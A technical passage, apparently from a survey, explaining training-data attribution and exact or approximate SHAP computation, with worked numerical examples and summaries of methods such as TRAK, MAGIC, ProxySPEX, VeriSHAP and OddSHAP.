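The formula quickly gives the effect of any chosen group, but it does not identify which group of k examples has the largest effect. Hu and colleagues note that a close variant of this search is NP-hard. Ranking examples by their individual effects and taking the top k can fail, even when those effects are exact. Recomputing the effects after each removal worked better in their experiments, including some with neural networks, but requires more computation. The search matters in practice because removing a few examples can change a result. Konrad and Kuschnig cite a case in which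 leaving out two countries nullifies an estimated effect of geography on economic development.

### When do individual effects add up?

The leverages of all n examples sum to d, the number of weights, so the average leverage is d/n. With 10 weights, it is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 100,000. So additivity usually improves for a group of fixed size as the dataset grows. But a group that is a fixed share of the data grows with the dataset, and the many small cross-leverages still add up.

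The sample mean is the simplest case. It is a linear model with only a constant, so d = 1 and every leverage is 1/n. Let e₁ and e₂ be the distances of two data points from the mean. Removing both shifts the mean by (e₁ + e₂)/(n − 2), but the individual effects sum to (e₁ + e₂)/(n − 1). For the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, removing 8 and 10 lowers the mean from 6 to 4. The individual effects are 0.5 and 1, so their sum of 1.5 is 25 per cent too small. For k removed points, the sum falls short by a share of (k − 1)/(n − 1):

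| Data points | Removed | Shortfall of the summed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |

Adding up individual effects can be much less accurate for groups of similar examples. Suppose a model has 10 weights, and 5 per cent of its n training examples are copies of one example with average leverage. There are then c = 0.05n copies, each with leverage h = 10/n, so ch = 0.5. Their joint effect is about twice the sum of their individual effects, however large n is.

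Experiments show the same tendency. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested influence functions on five datasets, with 1,700 groups of training examples per dataset. Each group contained between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples, and many consisted of similar examples. The summed influences tended to underestimate a group's actual effect in every setting, except for groups with a negative influence on the test loss.

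### Dividing a prediction among examples and their features

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so we can divide it exactly among the examples and then among the features of each example. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, write the prediction as

F(x*) = Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢ · xᵢₖ · uₖ, with u = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x*.

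Each term is the product of an example's label, one of its feature values and a number that depends on the test input. Once u is known, computing all the terms takes about n·d multiplications.

Their toy example has two features and the true rule y = x₁ + x₂. All training examples but one have x₂ = 0, and the remaining one is (0, c). For a test input (0, t), the prediction is tc²/(c² + λ). All of it comes from the second feature of the training example (0, c), because no other example contains information about that feature.

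With numbers, let the training inputs be (1,0), (2,0) and (0,2), so that the labels are 1, 2 and 2, and let λ = 1. For the test input (0,3), the prediction is 3 · 4/5 = 2.4. (The true value is 3, but the penalty shrinks the weights.) For the test input (6,3), the prediction is 7.4, and it divides as follows:

| Training example | Share from feature 1 | Share from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), label 1 | 1 | 0 |
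| (2,0), label 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0,2), label 2 | 0 | 2.4 |

These shares do not predict the effect of removing an example. In the earlier dataset with three labels of 3, setting λ = 0 gives shares of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The third example has the largest share, yet removing it would raise the prediction from 6 to 9. The division treats u as fixed, although u depends on all the training inputs. An example with label 0 always gets a share of 0, even if removing it would change the prediction.

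For deep vision models, Bacha and George replace the exact terms with gradients. In one test, a training image showed both a person and a dog. The person's region had the most influence on a test image labelled "person", and the dog's region on one labelled "dog".

### Shapley values for nearest neighbours

The group formula makes each coalition cheap for a linear model, but a Shapley value still sums over 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them unless we can treat many coalitions together. For the sample mean, grouping them by size is enough. If the mean of no data counts as 0, a data point's Shapley value is

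φᵢ = yᵢ/n + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) · eᵢ/(n − 1).

The last factor is the leave-one-out effect. For 1,000 points the bracket is about 6.5, because the Shapley value also averages over small training sets, in which each point matters more. This shortcut fails in a regression with several features, because a point's contribution then depends on which examples are in the coalition, not only on how many.

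A K-nearest-neighbour classifier allows a different tractable attribution. It stores the training examples and classifies a test input by a vote among the K closest, so removing an example requires no retraining. For a set S of training examples, let v(S) be the number of votes for a given class, divided by K, when only the examples in S are available. Number the examples from nearest to farthest from the test input, and let bᵢ be 1 if example i belongs to the class and 0 if not.

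To compare examples i and i + 1, add either one to a coalition that contains neither. Since they are adjacent in the ranking, the same examples are nearer than both. The result can differ only if the coalition has fewer than K of those i − 1 nearer examples, and the difference is then (bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁)/K. In a random order of arrival, an example is equally likely to come first, second or in any later place among itself and the i − 1 nearer ones. Fewer than K of them therefore precede it with probability min(K, i)/i, which gives

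φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁)/K · min(K, i)/i.

The farthest example gets a vote only if fewer than K others were added before it. If n is at least K, its value is bₙ/n, and the formula then gives all the other values in one pass. For instance, suppose K = 1 and there are four examples, all in the class except the second-nearest. From farthest to nearest, the values are 1/4, 1/4, −1/4 and 3/4. They sum to 1, the nearest example's full vote.

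Sorting the examples by distance takes about n·log n steps, and the pass takes n. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) reports this result and tests its algorithms on up to 10 million examples. The exact method was up to a thousand times faster than the baseline approximation.

If nearer neighbours have more weight in the prediction, the difference between two examples also depends on which other neighbours are present. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) handles this by grouping coalitions with the same K nearest examples, since more distant ones do not affect the output. The Shapley weights within each group sum to a simple expression, and the same table of groups can be used for all the examples, so the running time is again nearly linear in n.

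### What is lost in deep networks

Least squares has one best set of weights, which can be calculated with a formula for any subset of the data. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and the one that training approaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. There is no formula for the network that training would produce if a particular example were left out.

One alternative is to retrain on many random subsets and fit one score per example by linear regression, so that the scores of the included examples add up to the prediction. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) report in *TRAK* that accurate scores may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. Their own method, TRAK, approximates the network by a linear function of its parameters and uses the gradient of the output with respect to those parameters as an example's features. Its scores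 build on an approximation for logistic regression that, like the leave-one-out formula, combines a similarity, an error and a leverage. TRAK matched the retraining method on two benchmarks and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. EK-FAC, another widely used method, approximates the influence function by simplifying the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss.

These methods assume that the effect of removing a group of training examples is roughly the sum of its members' effects, as the documentation of the software library *Bergson* (2026) explains. The usual test of this assumption is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers draw random subsets of the training data, all of a fixed size, retrain a model on each, and rank the subsets by the model's output for a test input. They then rank the subsets by the sum of their examples' attribution scores. The linear datamodeling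 score is the correlation between the two rankings, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

The test scores only the ranking, so it misses some failures of additivity. Removing half of a large dataset shifts the sample mean by about twice the sum of the individual effects. This factor is the same for every subset of that size, so the ranking is perfect and the score is 1.

### How well do current methods predict retraining?

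Scores for deep networks have often been low. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) used TRAK to attribute the predictions of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and the highest score was about 0.21. Attributions computed from models 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19, so a small model can replace a large one with little loss in score. They blame the low scores on the attribution methods and on randomness in training.

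Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this randomness matters. Retraining twice on the same subset gives different outputs, which weakens the correlation even for a perfect method. If researchers average R retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation is multiplied by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ now stands for the variance from random training divided by the variance from the choice of subset. The last two columns below apply this formula to their median values of λ.

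| Model and dataset | λ | Ceiling with one retraining | Ceiling with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a fairly good method. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it. They can reproduce the usual five-retraining score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

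In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove the noise by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. They ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Their method, also called MAGIC, goes backwards through every step of training to compute the exact derivative of a test prediction's loss with respect to each training example's weight. This derivative is the influence function, which TRAK and EK-FAC approximate.

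To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. When they removed 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. The comparison may favour MAGIC somewhat, because the other methods estimate average effects over many training runs instead of effects on one particular run.

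MAGIC's accuracy declines as the share of removed data rises towards 20 per cent, because its linear approximation gets worse further from the full dataset. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the example weights, and many standard procedures do not. A few hundred preliminary training steps can fix this, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

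This method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for every test prediction. One prediction on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on a single processor, much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but a thousand predictions would take a thousand times as long. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by using the linearity of derivatives. One backward pass can compute the scores for a weighted combination of many predictions, and they estimate the scores for each prediction from a few well-chosen combinations. They propose one way of choosing combinations to recover the scores and another to rank subsets well. Both did better than existing alternatives on their intended task, for an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

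### Repeated information

Even perfect individual scores cannot capture when training examples can substitute for one another or have an effect only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of training data, where the output is 1 if the training set contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4. The summed scores predict 1/2 both for groups 1 and 2 and for groups 1 and 3, but the true outputs are 0 and 1 respectively.

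Language models often learn the same fact from many documents, so this problem is likely to be common. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They measured what share of a fact's documents each method ranked at the top. In one task, as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, though the invented facts contained distinctive words that made this easy.

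Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how the methods score documents. Only a few words in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their scores. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. A word the model has learned well therefore gets a score near zero, just as a training example with no residual has no effect in least squares. When they used a loss without this factor and kept only the highest-scoring words, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

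They also tested the change of loss on a separate benchmark of real facts, by removing the documents that each method ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40 per cent instead of 8 for TRAK with the new loss, and by 46 per cent instead of 30 for EK-FAC with both changes. A small leave-one-out effect may still be correct for a document whose content appears in 49 others, because removing that document alone would hardly change the model, even if removing all 50 could erase the fact.

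## Can a deep model be built or analysed so that it factorises?

A deep model's attributions factorise if its architecture tightly restricts how features interact, for example by using narrow layers and simple weights, or by combining features only in pairs. Most existing networks have no such restrictions, so researchers either fit a simpler model that factorises, or compute bounds or estimates for the network's own SHAP values.

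### Replacing numbers with matrices

In a product of one-feature factors, each feature contributes one number. If each feature contributes a small matrix instead, the product can represent far more functions. Such a product is a tensor train:

F(x) = A₁(x₁) · A₂(x₂) · … · A_d(x_d).

Each matrix Aᵢ(xᵢ) depends only on the value of feature i. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so their product is a number. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A model with d binary features is a tensor with d indices and 2^d entries, one for each input, and a tensor train stores it as a chain of small pieces. A tensor network can connect such pieces in any pattern.

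The rank of a train is the side length of its largest matrix, so a train of rank 1 is a single product. Rank 2 is enough for the model that checks whether the features in every pair (x, y) match. For each pair, we multiply the row (1 − x, x) by the column (1 − y, y) to get (1 − x)(1 − y) + xy, which is 1 if the features match and 0 if not. With 60 features, the train has 60 small pieces, while a sum of products needs over a billion terms. The rank depends on the order of the features. If all 30 x features come before all the y features, the rank rises to 2³⁰, because the matrices in the middle of the train need a row or column for every combination of x values.

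If the features are independent, the formula for SHAP values is the same as for a single product, except that the two numbers in each bracket become the feature's matrix at the input and the average of that matrix over the data.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that exact interventional SHAP values can also be computed in polynomial time when features are correlated, if the data distribution is itself a tensor train. This covers independent features, datasets, Markov chains and hidden Markov models. The method uses three trains: one for the model, one for the distribution and one for the Shapley weights. The third goes through the features in order and tracks the feature to be scored and the number of known features so far. For each feature, a switch gives the model either the input's value or a value from the data. Merging the trains piece by piece gives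 a single train that produces the scores.

A tensor train also suits parallel computing. Many processors can multiply neighbouring matrices at the same time, then multiply neighbouring results, so 1,024 features need only 10 rounds. Decision trees, linear models and ensembles that add their trees' outputs all convert to tensor trains, so they get the same speed-up. But the number of processors in the proof grows with the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features that is at least 10 billion, so the speed-up is largely theoretical for now.

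Marzouk and colleagues show that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape. They prove this by writing each clause of a logical formula as a small tensor train and multiplying the trains together. The resulting network is small, but merging m trains of rank 2 into a single train can give rank 2ᵐ.

### Why width matters in binarised networks

In a binarised neural network, every weight and every neuron output is either 1 or −1. Each neuron counts the inputs that agree in sign with their weights, and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold. Let W be the number of neurons in the widest layer and R the largest threshold. Marzouk and colleagues convert such a network into a tensor train in time R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of features.

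R^W comes from the counts we keep as we read the features one at a time. To work out the first layer's output, we need only a running count for each of its W neurons, and we can stop counting at R. There are at most (R + 1)^W combinations of counts, and the train's matrices need one row for each. With thresholds of 5, this is 216 rows for 3 neurons and about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ for 20. The later layers depend only on the first layer's W outputs, so adding layers adds comparatively little work.

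| What is limited | Exact SHAP values for binarised networks |
|---|---|
| Depth | NP-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | Polynomial for any fixed width, but with the width in the exponent |
| Width and thresholds | Fixed-parameter tractable |

Limiting the depth does not help because, as with ReLU networks, a single hidden layer can encode any formula if it is wide enough.

Computing SHAP values is #P-hard for a single sigmoid neuron, so limiting the width does not make ordinary networks tractable. Binarised weights matter because they limit a neuron with n inputs to n + 1 different counts. Small whole-number weights similarly keep a perceptron's possible totals few enough for dynamic programming.

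These results are compatible with the older theorem that much deeper networks are harder to explain. That theorem concerns finding the fewest features that must change to alter a prediction in ReLU networks of unlimited width, and even the shallower networks it compares are hard to explain. The newer result concerns SHAP values for binarised networks, where depth adds only a polynomial factor once the width is fixed.

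### Networks that combine features in pairs

Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, propose a network for tables of data, such as those that insurers use to set prices. It first turns each feature into a short list of numbers. For every pair of features, a small network takes both lists, together with some learned numbers specific to that pair, and produces a value h between 0 and 1. All pairs share this small network. The output is

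F(x) = g( b + Σ wⱼₖ · hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, and g is a fixed output function. On a widely used French dataset of motor insurance claims, the network predicted claim frequency better than classical models and several recent neural networks.

If g is the identity, two feature orders are enough to compute exact SHAP values under the interventional rule. We add the features one by one in any order, then repeat this in the reverse order. An interaction between two features takes effect when the second of them is added. Each feature in the pair comes second in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging its contributions over both orders gives it half of the interaction, which is its Shapley share.

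For example, let F = 4·x₁x₂ + 2·x₂x₃, with the input (1,1,1) and the background row (0,0,0):

| Order of arrival | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With q features, each order passes through q + 1 coalitions, from none known to all known. The two orders therefore take 2(q + 1) network evaluations per background row. For 20 features and 100 rows, this is 4,200 evaluations, while evaluating every coalition would take about 105 million.

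The shortcut fails for interactions among three features. For x₁x₂x₃ with the same input and background row, the two orders above give scores of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. An exponential g, which would keep a predicted claim frequency positive, causes the same problem because it turns a sum of pairwise terms into a product in which all features interact. The scores are then exact only for the sum inside g, just as the simple scores for logistic regression are exact only for the log-odds.

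### Fitting a sparse model to a language model

Architectural limits are no help with a language model that someone has already trained. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, instead assume that only a few interactions among the words of a given input matter. Their method fits a simpler model, called a proxy, to the language model's behaviour on variants of that input. A feature can be a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. The method replaces unknown features with a mask, so each v(S) takes one run of the model. It has four steps:

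1. Mask random subsets of the features and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the output from which features are masked.
3. Rewrite the trees as a weighted sum of parity functions and keep the terms with the largest weights. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tasks.
4. If it improves the predictions, refit the weights to the recorded outputs.

SHAP values for the proxy then have a simple formula. Each parity function here depends on which features in some set T are known. If T has an odd number of features, the function is 1 when no features are known and −1 when all are, so by symmetry and efficiency each feature in T scores −2/|T|. If T has an even number of features, the function is 1 in both cases, and every feature scores 0. Multiplying these scores by the terms' weights and adding them up gives exact SHAP values for the proxy, but only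 estimates for the language model.

The trees help because a strong interaction among several features often comes with strong interactions among fewer of them. If three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too, so a tree can find the interaction by adding one word at a time. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks. When they dropped one feature from a strong interaction, the remaining set was also among the strongest interactions more than 80 per cent of the time.

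They tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Model | Features per input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64–128 sentences |
| Reasoning about paragraphs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256–512 words |
| Matching images with captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

They measured how much of the variation in the model's output the proxy explained on 1,000 new random masks per input. On average, ProxySPEX did about 15 to 25 per cent better than the lasso, a linear regression that scores features separately. Removing the features ProxySPEX picked out also changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing the lasso's. An earlier method, SPEX, makes the same sparsity assumption but does not use the link between large and small interactions. It needs about 20,000 model runs for 100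 features, and ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many. The number of runs is still large, reaching 16,384 in the tests for a 256-word review.

The method can fail badly when many interactions matter. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if all 20 words of a sentence are present, and 0 otherwise. Its expansion has over a million parity functions, all with weights of the same size. A random mask leaves all 20 words in place about once in a million tries, so a few thousand runs will almost certainly all return 0. The proxy then gives every word a score of 0, when the correct score is 1/20. A user can detect this error because the scores should sum to 1, but would miss errors that cancel in the sum.

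Even a proxy that predicts well on random masks can have inaccurate SHAP values. For a review of 256 words, nearly all random masks keep between 104 and 152 words, while the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. The proxy may therefore predict poorly for small and large coalitions without the test showing it. The evidence that large interactions come with smaller ones is also limited, because it comes from DistilBERT and CLIP rather than the larger Llama models and relies on interactions identified by SPEX, which itself assumes sparsity.

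### Bounds for an ordinary network

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that makes no assumption about which interactions matter. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each interventional SHAP value of an ordinary network. The exact value is guaranteed to lie within these bounds, which narrow as the algorithm runs until they meet.

VeriSHAP adapts a technique from neural network verification, the field that proves facts about a network for whole ranges of inputs. The technique, bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. VeriSHAP applies it to groups of coalitions. A group specifies that some features are known and others unknown, and leaves the rest open. If a group fixes s features besides the one being scored, and r of them are known, its coalitions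 have a total Shapley weight of

1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from s. The algorithm multiplies each group's weight by the bounds on the feature's contribution and adds up the results. It then splits groups with wide bounds in two by fixing one more feature.

Take the network F = relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), with the input (1,1,1) and the background row (0,0,0). To score x₁:

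1. With x₂ and x₃ open, x₁ adds between 0 and 1, so its score lies between 0 and 1.
2. Split on x₂. If x₂ is unknown, x₁ adds exactly 0. If x₂ is known, x₁ adds between 0 and 1. Each group has weight 1/2, so the score lies between 0 and 1/2.
3. Split the second group on x₃. If x₃ is unknown, x₁ adds 0. If x₃ is known, x₁ adds 1, and this group has weight 1/3. The score is exactly 1/3.

The algorithm needed three groups for four coalitions, which saves little. But for the same kind of network with 60 features, it needs 60 groups instead of 2⁵⁹ coalitions. A linear model takes a single step, because a feature adds the same amount to every coalition. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so the method is fast if a few splits are enough to reach groups on which the network is linear or nearly linear. In the worst case, it has to split until each group is a single coalition.

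Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small networks, using 100 background rows and one graphics processor. The table gives median times over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means the true score differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10 per cent of the network's output. A dash means the run reached the ten-minute limit or ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
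|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 1 of 8 neurons | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 1 of 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | 3 of 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 2 of 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 2 of 8 | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 of 32 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 2 of 32 | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 of 32 | 13 s | – | – |

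A standard program that lists all coalitions took 9 seconds for the 20 features of the German dataset, but ran out of memory on the larger datasets. Bounds of 10 per cent are enough to identify a dominant feature, but may not show whether a feature with a small score counts for or against the prediction.

Network size is a poor guide to running time. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP could not produce tight bounds, even though one of the networks had just two hidden layers of four neurons. On the Mushroom data, the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters as the hidden layer widened from one neuron to 32,768. Most of these networks were equally accurate, and Boetius and colleagues suggest that they had learned similar decision boundaries. The complexity of the function matters more than the size of the network, and the width of the initial bounds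 was a good predictor of the computation required.

VeriSHAP computed exact scores for the 64 squares of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds, although there are 2⁶⁴ coalitions, because the output was constant across many of them. This was probably due in part to the all-black reference image, since replacing a square that is already black changes nothing. For the same reason, black squares receive no credit.

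### Estimates that use only half of the function

When exact values and bounds take too long, sampling remains. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, improve on it by discarding a part of v that cannot affect the scores. Every value function is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and for its complement (all the other features), and an odd part, which changes sign between the two:

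v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2.

The even part contributes nothing to any SHAP value. If feature i joins S in one order, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the reverse order. For an even function, the second contribution is v(S) − v(S ∪ {i}), which cancels the first. This cancellation is also why two opposite orders suffice for the pairwise network. In terms of parity functions, an interaction between two features consists of a constant, two one-feature terms and one two-feature term. The two-feature term is even, so its contributions cancel across the two orders, and each one-feature term contributes the same amount in every order.

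The OddSHAP estimator works for any model. It samples coalitions together with their complements and uses the ProxySPEX approach to choose a limited number of parity functions with an odd number of features. It then fits a weighted regression on these functions and computes the SHAP values of the fitted regression.

Fumagalli and colleagues point out that scores taken directly from a proxy can stay wrong, however many times we run the model, if the proxy cannot represent the true function. OddSHAP's regression corrects this because it always includes the one-feature terms and uses weights under which the best fit to all coalitions has the same SHAP values as the original function. A poor choice of interactions therefore makes the estimate noisier, but the error still vanishes as the sample approaches all 2^d coalitions.

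The experiments compared OddSHAP with ten other methods on eight benchmarks, using about 100 model evaluations per feature. The table shows mean squared errors, which depend on the output's units and so are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Features | OddSHAP | Best other method | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Estate | 15 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
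| ViT16 (images) | 16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer | 30 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| IL60 | 60 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CG60 | 60 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NHANES | 79 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crime | 101 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 5.3 |

On the four benchmarks with 60 or more features, OddSHAP's error was four to six times smaller than the next best method's. On the four with fewer features, another method did better, though not always the same one. The proxy alone had between 3.5 and 100 times OddSHAP's error across all eight benchmarks.

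Unlike VeriSHAP, OddSHAP does not guarantee a bound on its error for a particular prediction. The ranking of estimators can also change with the type of model. Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to test other estimators on neural networks, and found that the accuracy of TreeMSR, a tree-based method, varied widely between datasets. Earlier tests on tree models had not revealed this variation.

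## Does a computable attribution tell us anything about the model?

An attribution is informative if it narrows down which function the model could be. A single set of SHAP values can determine a linear model completely, but for a decision tree of unknown depth it puts almost no constraint on the output at any other particular input. The amount of computation an attribution needs depends on the model, but how informative it is also depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

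### What does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The recipient knows that the model belongs to some class, such as all trees of depth 3 or less. The explanation narrows the set of functions in the class that have the same output as the model at the input x₀ to those that would also get the same explanation there. It is non-trivial if this removes at least one function, and informative if it also lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set.

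Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Suppose n inputs are drawn from the data distribution, and each is labelled 1 or −1 with equal probability. A function's score is the average, over the n inputs, of its output times the label. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score that any function in the set achieves, averaged over many draws of inputs and labels. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a set that can fit every labelling, and 0 for a set with only one function. For n = 1, it is half the gap between the highest and lowest outputs that the set allows at an input, averaged over inputs.

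An explanation that always names the applicant's largest feature value is trivial by this definition, because it does not depend on the model. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is also trivial, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

The gradient of a tree of depth 3 or less is non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient is almost always zero. Observing a zero gradient at x₀ rules out only the trees that jump exactly there, and moving the threshold of any such tree slightly gives one that fits the same labels and has zero gradient at x₀.

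### One explanation can determine a linear model

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear models with bounded weights. The gradient gives all the weights and the prediction then gives the constant, so only one such model fits both.

SHAP values also determine a linear model's weights wherever no feature is at its average, since the closed form for linear models gives wⱼ = φⱼ/(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we know that its weight lies between −1 and 1. If we know the prediction at x₀ = 1, the complexity for n = 1 is 1/2. A SHAP value of 0.3 then implies a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the complexity falls to 0. But at x₀ = 1/2, every linear model has a SHAP value of 0, so the score is trivial.

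Prior knowledge also affects what a reader can infer from the scores of 7/24 at (1,1,1), which the product x₁·x₂·x₃ and a linear function can share. A reader who knows that the model is linear can compute each weight as (7/24)/(1/2) = 7/12, but one who knows only that it has three binary features cannot rule out the product.

### Trees with and without a depth limit

Günther and colleagues then consider trees with continuous features and outputs between −1 and 1, using the interventional rule. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the class of trees has no depth limit.

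The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value of a continuous feature with x₀. So we can make a tree fit any labels on a random sample without changing its SHAP values at x₀:

1. Put a tiny box around each sampled input, small enough to avoid every input that shares a value with x₀. Set the output inside the box to the label.
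2. Adjust the output slightly in some other region to restore the average.

For instance, ten boxes that each contain 0.01 per cent of the data change the average by at most 0.002. Changing the output by 0.02 over a tenth of the data is enough to compensate. The altered tree fits every label and keeps the same prediction and SHAP values at x₀. The complexity is therefore 1 with or without the explanation. The construction still works if the recipient has explanations for a thousand inputs, because the boxes can avoid all the values in those inputs.

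The proposition does not account for one extreme case. If the average output is 1, the highest value allowed, the tree must output 1 almost everywhere, and the recipient can work this out from the SHAP values.

For any fixed depth limit K, SHAP values are informative for every tree and every input, provided the sample size n in the complexity measure is large enough. The proof chooses a sample whose labels a tree can fit only by using all 2ᴷ leaves, with every split inside a small region. The outermost labels then determine the tree's output in most of the space, so its average output can vary only slightly. By efficiency, the SHAP values give the model's true average, and the labels are chosen to force a different one. Trees that fit these labels can match the model's prediction, but not its SHAP values.

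A tree with one feature shows how much a depth limit can matter. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tree outputs 1 below 0.5 and −1 above. At x₀ = 0.3 the prediction is 1, the average is 0 and the SHAP value is 1. If we know that the tree has only one test, its threshold must lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and its output above the threshold must lie between −1 and −0.43. For n = 1, the complexity falls from 1 to 0.31. If the tree may have depth 2, it can have up to four steps, which are enough to produce any output at one further input and restore the average elsewhere, so the complexity for n = 1 stays at 1. The explanation is still informative for large enough n, but the theorem does not establish how informative.

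How informative a tree's SHAP values are depends on the depth limit the recipient knows, not on the tree's actual depth. Even a tree with a single test has uninformative SHAP values for someone who thinks it could have any depth. TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for a deep tree in polynomial time, so SHAP values can be tractable to compute and still uninformative.

Restricting an ensemble to shallow trees does not make its SHAP values informative if the number of trees is unlimited. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are also uninformative for generalised additive models whose components are trees of any depth, although the closed form makes these values easy to compute. A sum of enough single-test trees can represent any such model, so the result also covers boosted ensembles of the shallowest possible trees.

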